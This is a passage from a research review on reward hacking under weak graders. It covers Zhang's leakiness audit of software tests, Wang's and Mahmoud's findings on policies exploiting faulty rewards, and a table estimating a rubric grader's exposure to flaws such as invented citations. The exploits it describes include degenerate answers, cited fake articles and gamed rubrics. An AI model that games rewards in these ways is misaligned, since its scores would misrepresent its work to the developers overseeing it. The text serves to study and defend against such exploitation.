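Even a correct prediction of where the reward will be wrong may not predict damage. Zhang tested this on programming tasks and registered the main predictions in advance. One group of policies earned rewards by passing the original software tests, about three per task. The other group had to pass about 105 extra tests per task instead. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks, 400 training steps and five repeats.

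Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model. A task's *leakiness* was the fraction of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. Like exposure, this audit uses the model's own output as well as the checker.

Leakiness predicted which tasks would produce false positives. Its rank correlation with each task's share of undeserved rewards during training was 0.80, and 0.81 and 0.70 in two other model families. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

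Yet the policies trained with the weak tests were hardly any worse. On new tasks, they trailed the other group by 0.20 percentage points, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. The share of undeserved rewards didn't grow during training either.

The kind of error probably explains this. A policy can answer any maths problem with a lone opening brace, so each reward for that answer makes the policy more likely to use it everywhere. The wrong programs were ordinary, task-specific mistakes that the untrained model already made. In the largest persistent group, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. For a rubric grader, this suggests prioritising flaws that a policy could repeat on any question, such as an invented citation, over a misreading of one unusual criterion.

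Scattered mistakes can still be harmful. The wrong solutions in Wang's study were also ordinary errors, but weak graders came to accept nearly all of them. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the grader, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

### How far the results carry over

Most of this evidence comes from small policies. Lyu and colleagues, Wang, and Zhang used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and CHERRL used one with 4 billion. Only Mahmoud and colleagues tested larger policies, repeating the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This suggests that policy size makes little difference within this range, but the runs covered only one weak grader and one subject. Wang cites earlier work in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards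 more, sometimes after a sudden change, and points out that tests on two small policies can't rule this out.

A more capable policy may also find exploits that no tester has listed. Exposure can rank only the patterns a tester thought of, and Lyu and colleagues used 14 that other researchers had published. An attacker that reads the rubric, as in ImpossibleRubrics, can add to the list, but its success doesn't show how often the policy would try the same exploits.

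The experiments depended on planting patterns in the policy, which also limits what they show. So far, exposure has correctly predicted an exploit only in runs where fine-tuning had first made the patterns far more common than they naturally were. The two-pattern runs came closer to realistic conditions, since other researchers have found that exploits making up about 1% of fine-tuning data are enough for the behaviour to return in training.

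The graders also differ from real rubric graders. Lyu and colleagues and Wang used graders that accepted or rejected a whole answer, and Zhang used software tests. CHERRL used rubrics, but it gave a bonus to every answer in which a detector found the habit, a simpler pattern than a real grader's uneven mistakes. None of these studies measured a rubric grader's false positive rate for each flaw family before training and then checked which families the policy exploited. That experiment would be the most direct test of the methods described here.

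### Estimating exposure for the ice grader

A developer can still use exposure to decide what to repair first. The stress tests provide the false positive rates, and the developer can estimate propensity by sampling the starting policy and counting how often each flaw occurs. The table combines invented propensities with approximate error rates from the ice grader's record, assuming that all 256 answers in a step are to questions like this one.

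| Flaw | Share of the policy's answers | Grader misses it | Misses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% figure missing, before the repair | 20% | 35% | 17.9 |
| 9% figure missing, after the repair | 20% | 2% | 1.0 |
| False claim that no criterion covers | 0.5% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Lattice missing, invented article cited | 1% | 4% | 0.1 |

The missing figure was clearly the most urgent repair. The most exposed weakness is now the gap the developer left open, even though the policy rarely makes the kind of claim it affects. A flaw that never appears in 4,000 sampled answers could still occur in up to about 0.075% of answers, or one answer in every five training steps.

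An answer with a false claim about icebergs keeps its points but gains none, so training does not directly make such claims more common. It doesn't discourage them either, and they can spread if they tend to appear alongside something that earns credit. Citing an invented article does raise the score when the grader awards it the 4 lattice points, but the habit should still fade as long as the grader credits it less often than it credits the policy's average answer.

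The threshold of 1.92 from the maths experiments shouldn't serve as a pass mark here, because those experiments used one small policy, whole-answer rewards and runs of 300 steps. Propensities also change as the policy learns. The developer already plans to have someone read a sample of answers every 50 steps, and counting the flaws in that sample would keep the second column of the table up to date.
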